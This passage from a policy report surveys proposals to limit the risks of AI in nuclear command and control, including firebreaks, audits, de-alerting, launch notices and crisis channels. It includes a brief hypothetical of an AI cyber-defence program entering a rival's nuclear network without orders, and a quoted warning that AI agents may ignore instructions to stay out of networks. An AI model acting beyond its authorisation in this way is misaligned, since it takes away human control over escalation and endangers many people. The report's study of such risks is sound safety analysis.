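- national audits and common standards for testing
- a channel for reporting malfunctions during a crisis
- a joint declaration by the five leaders, and eventually an intergovernmental agency

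An air gap means that no cable or radio link connects two systems. With an air gap between the warning and launch networks, a warning program that raised a false alarm could not send a launch order, and a hacker who got into the warning network could not easily reach the launch network. But a president who believed a false alarm could still order a launch.

The framework covers far more of the chain than a launch ban. It lists ten reasons why states may not agree to it, including secrecy, mistrust and the fear of losing a strategic advantage. The participants were experts and former officials rather than government delegations, and the framework would initially leave out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

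If bans prove impossible, Su and colleagues suggest regulating what states do with AI instead. Their models are two US-Soviet agreements, one from 1972 on incidents at sea and one from 1989 on dangerous military activities. States could, for example, agree how far underwater drones must stay from other states' missile submarines. This would address the fear of losing a second strike, which a launch ban does not. States could partly check compliance, since a submarine crew might detect a drone that came too close. But they could not check whether a rival was using AI on shore to search sonar recordings for submarines.

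Two participants in a long-running US–China dialogue made similar proposals before the Washington summit of September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a ban on autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words for different degrees of autonomy. Neither government has endorsed the proposals, and the victim of an attack might be unable to tell whether a person or a program had started it.

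### National reviews, firebreaks and audits

A state can review its own systems without waiting for an agreement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent and regular checks for anything that could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised nuclear use. The United States carried one out in 2022. Isabelle Williams argues that AI may undermine some assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

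Such reviews could find hidden dependencies, such as two warning channels that use the same program. Reviewers with security clearances could examine secrets that no state would show a rival. They would need to understand both nuclear operations and advanced AI, and Williams says that few people in either field understand the other. The task is also very large, because the roughly 250 American NC3 systems could form 31,125 pairs (250 × 249 ÷ 2). Most pairs probably never exchange data, but the reviewers would have to find out which do.

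A government could ignore a review's findings, and a software update could make them outdated. Other states would learn little beyond the fact that the review had taken place. Su and colleagues suggest that states that already cooperate on nuclear matters could develop common methods for assessing AI risks.

The Arms Control Association wants the nuclear powers to go further and agree on operational safeguards that put human control into practice. In *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), published in the association's journal, Arms Control Today, Kimball proposes "firebreaks", automated barriers that block any step towards nuclear use until a person approves it. He would also keep AI used in warning and launch systems physically disconnected from launch authority. States would regularly give a standing group of government experts reports on their AI tools and how they manage the risks. His later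 editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), also calls for technical talks on firebreaks and independent audits.

A firebreak can stop software from acting alone, but it can't stop a person from approving a launch based on the software's output. It could also fail and block a genuine order, so military planners would probably want as few firebreaks as possible. Audits and reports could also cover warning and advice systems, but each state would have to trust the auditors with its most closely guarded secrets.

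Kimball considers national policies inadequate because governments can change them. He prefers binding agreements, which are harder to get. None of the nuclear powers voted for resolution 80/23, which only urged them to publish their policies, so they seem unlikely to start reporting regularly to an expert group soon. In his editorial, Kimball concedes that serious dialogue among the major powers may appear unlikely.

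### Safer systems and procedures

Engineers and officers can adopt many safeguards without a treaty. One is to keep sensor channels independent until people compare them, with separate software, computers and displays, because even a small overlap in errors makes joint false alarms far more common. Redundant programs trained on different data, which the Future of Life Institute also recommends, can add some protection.

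Officers also need a way to reach a decision without AI, using direct sensor feeds, telephone lines and written procedures. Su and colleagues mention a shutdown mechanism, similar to one that technology companies promised in 2024 for AI models that pose intolerable risks. Switching off a warning program during an alert would be dangerous if nobody knew how to continue without it, so staff would have to practise with the program turned off, ideally without notice. The backup could expose a false alarm, as direct feeds did in 1979, even if people cannot examine as much data as the software.

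A display should also show uncertainty and disagreement. If five programs analyse a launch, and three identify missiles while two identify falling debris, a screen that shows only "attack likely" hides the disagreement. A better screen would show each program's result, the sensors it used, and what officers should see next if the attack is real, such as a radar track within ten minutes. One officer could have the job of arguing that the alarm is false. Officers would need time to read and discuss all this, so designers would have to choose what matters most.

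Two-person action already protects the launch itself, and commanders could require it for warnings too. Suppose that each of two officers recognises 80 per cent of the software's false alarms, and a warning goes to the leader only if both confirm it. If they judge independently, 4 per cent of false alarms get through (0.2 × 0.2). But if the second officer simply copies the first half of the time, 12 per cent get through:

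0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.12

Two officers checking a warning should use different data feeds and record their answers before they talk. Requiring both to confirm the warning could also block real ones. If each officer independently rejects 5 per cent of real warnings, nearly 10 per cent will be rejected by at least one of them. It would be safer for a disagreement to trigger another check than to cancel the warning.

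In testing against deception, a team attacks the system as an enemy would, by jamming sensors, imitating a missile's signal or corrupting training data. This can reveal weaknesses, but passing the test proves only that one team failed with the methods it tried. Shanahan warns that it will be far harder to enforce prohibitions on AI agents, programs that can act across networks on their own, than to direct them to a task. Denying an agent access to a nuclear network is therefore safer than instructing it to stay out.

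Developers should also repeat the tests after every update, because retraining can fix one error and introduce another. They can replay old sensor recordings to the new version, but if it gives no false alarms on ten years of recordings, they can be 95 per cent confident only that it will average fewer than about one every three years (3 ÷ 3,650 days is about 1 in 1,200 days). The result would be even weaker evidence if they had trained the program on the same recordings. They could also run both versions side by side for several months and keep the old one ready.

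Outsiders could verify very little of this. A state would nevertheless benefit from these safeguards even if its rivals never learned about them.

### Measures that buy time

Most of these checks take longer than a leader may have. The Future of Life Institute (2023) considers it unlikely that anyone could independently verify an AI system's conclusions while a missile is in flight. Several proposals would therefore remove the deadline for deciding, whatever software a state uses.

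Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from prompt retaliation, which includes launch on warning. If leaders waited for nuclear explosions before they retaliated, a false alarm could not lead to a launch, though an accidental explosion still might. But an attack could destroy the land-based missiles and kill the leaders before they responded. Rivals also could not verify the change, since the missiles would remain ready and a leader could reverse the policy in minutes.

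States appear to be moving in the opposite direction. Su and colleagues find that states with launch-on-warning policies seem to be growing more committed to them. The United States says China may be adopting such a policy. Some analysts think India is building the capability too, partly because it stores missiles in sealed canisters that allow crews to keep the warheads attached.

Taking missiles off high alert, or "de-alerting", would make a quick launch physically impossible. Crews could remove the warheads or another essential part and store them elsewhere, so that a launch would take hours or days to prepare. This would protect against false alarms, panic and crews acting without orders. Inspectors could check land-based missiles fairly easily, but submarines are harder to check because inspecting them at sea would reveal where they are.

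Opponents of de-alerting warn that a crisis could start a race to re-alert. Suppose countries A and B both need 24 hours to put their warheads back on their missiles. A starts secretly, and B finds out six hours later and starts too. A's missiles would be ready six hours before B's. Fearing this, B might start at the first rumour, and A might mistake B's precaution for preparation to attack. Missiles already on alert avoid this problem because their crews do not have to make visible preparations.

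The danger of A's lead depends on whether B has weapons that A cannot destroy. If all of B's 300 warheads are in storage on land, A might hope to destroy them. If B has another 100 on submarines that A cannot find, A would face devastating retaliation and gain little by striking first. Slower re-alerting would give diplomats more time but would not shorten A's lead. Permanent inspectors at the storage sites could shorten it by detecting re-alerting sooner. De-alerting is therefore safest when both sides have secure submarines and can quickly detect re-alerting on land.

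A promise of no first use addresses the danger that a state will deliberately start a nuclear war. It does not protect against false alarms, because a leader who believed one would think he was striking second. India and China both promise no first use, yet outside analysts or governments suspect both of being interested in launch on warning. If rivals believed the promise, they might be less likely to believe a warning of attack. However, they could not verify it, and allies who depend on the threat of first use would object. Kimball proposes a related declaration that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack.

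Launch notifications and joint warning centres help people identify real launches, such as tests, exercises and scientific rockets. States can verify a notice by comparing it with their sensor data. The notice must also reach the officers and software that assess the launch, as one failed to do in Russia in 1995. A state could announce a false test to disguise an attack, so a notice should reduce suspicion but not end the assessment. A notice could not explain a false signal from a faulty computer, but officers at a joint centre could ask their counterparts whether they had launched anything.

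### Why software is hard to verify

Traditional arms control limits objects that other states can count. Kimball proposes freezing the number of strategic launchers. Russia and the United States each have fewer than 800, and China has an estimated 550, including empty silos. States could check much of such a freeze from a distance. They could not count software in the same way, because a state can copy a program, change it after an inspection or hide it on another computer.

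A state could use a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file, to prove that an approved program had not been altered, because any change to the file would change the code. But the state could not use the fingerprint to prove that its warning centre was running that program, or that no other program was running beside it.

Occasional inspections would not help much either. Suppose one of 250 systems contained a forbidden program and inspectors visited ten systems at random each year. They would have a 4 per cent chance of visiting that system each year and would need about 17 years for an even chance of finding the program. The operators could also replace the program before a visit.

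More thorough inspections would expose secrets. An inspector who learned how a program recognises missiles might work out how to deceive it, and one who saw how its network was connected would know where to attack. A state could therefore refuse inspection even if it had kept its promises. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) sets out five principles for using AI in this field, one of which is to recognise that international verification is difficult. The Future of Life Institute says that demanding any transparency about such algorithms may be "utopian", and would leave that aim for the distant future.

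States can still declare where they use AI, which decisions they reserve for people and how they test their systems. Outsiders can compare these declarations with budgets, contracts and official testimony. For example, Kimball quotes Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. Correll was speaking about the analysis of large amounts of data, so his statement is not evidence that AI assesses nuclear attacks, but it gives other governments a reason to ask whether AI does. These comparisons are less useful for states that publish little.

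Nuclear-armed states could compare their methods without revealing code. Officials could discuss how many officers must confirm a warning, how often staff practise without software, or what they test after an update. Each side has a reason to give useful advice, because a false alarm in its rival's system could lead the rival to attack. The Future of Life Institute suggests periodic technical meetings and a meeting of senior military leaders every two years. These meetings could help an honest state correct a mistake, but they would not show whether a state was lying.

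Crisis channels are for use after something has gone wrong. AI systems on both sides might respond to each other's actions and create a feedback loop, which the Future of Life Institute calls "artificial escalation". Suppose an American cyber-defence program enters a Chinese nuclear network without orders. An American officer could call to say that nobody had ordered the intrusion and that his side was stopping it. An attacker might say the same, so the call would be more convincing if the Chinese operators could see the intrusion stop.

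Jiang proposes a military hotline for such incidents, and Su and colleagues think India and Pakistan could particularly benefit from one. The United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that it has no mechanism for enforcement or verification. The channel could still help prevent a war if officials with enough authority answer quickly and have practised using it.

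The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | Step of NC3 covered | Force | Can other states verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bill against autonomous launch | Target selection, launch decision and execution | Binding US law, if passed | The law, but not the software |
| International ban on autonomous nuclear weapons | Execution and delivery | Treaty or joint pledge | Vehicles partly, software hardly |
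| Exclusion of all AI decision support | Advice, and probably warning | Recommendation | No |
| Ban on AI target selection | Planning and advice | Preferably a binding agreement | No |
| Disclosure of generative AI | Intelligence and advice | National rule | No |
| Framework for the five powers | Warning to execution | Declaration and voluntary measures | Mostly no |
| Rules for drones near submarines | None directly; protects the second strike | Agreement on conduct | Partly, by observing the drones |
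| Fail-safe reviews | The whole chain and connected systems | National decision | Only that a review took place |
| Firebreaks, reports and audits | Warning to execution | Preferably a binding agreement | Partly, if states admit auditors |
| Technical and procedural safeguards | Mostly warning and assessment | National rules | Hardly |
| End to launch on warning | Decision | National policy or agreement | No |
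| De-alerting | Execution | National policy or agreement | Largely on land, poorly at sea |
| No first use | Decision | Political promise or treaty | No |
| Launch notices and joint centres | Warning | Agreement | Yes, against observed launches |
| Crisis channel for AI incidents | Assessment and decision | Voluntary agreement | That it works, but not that callers are honest |
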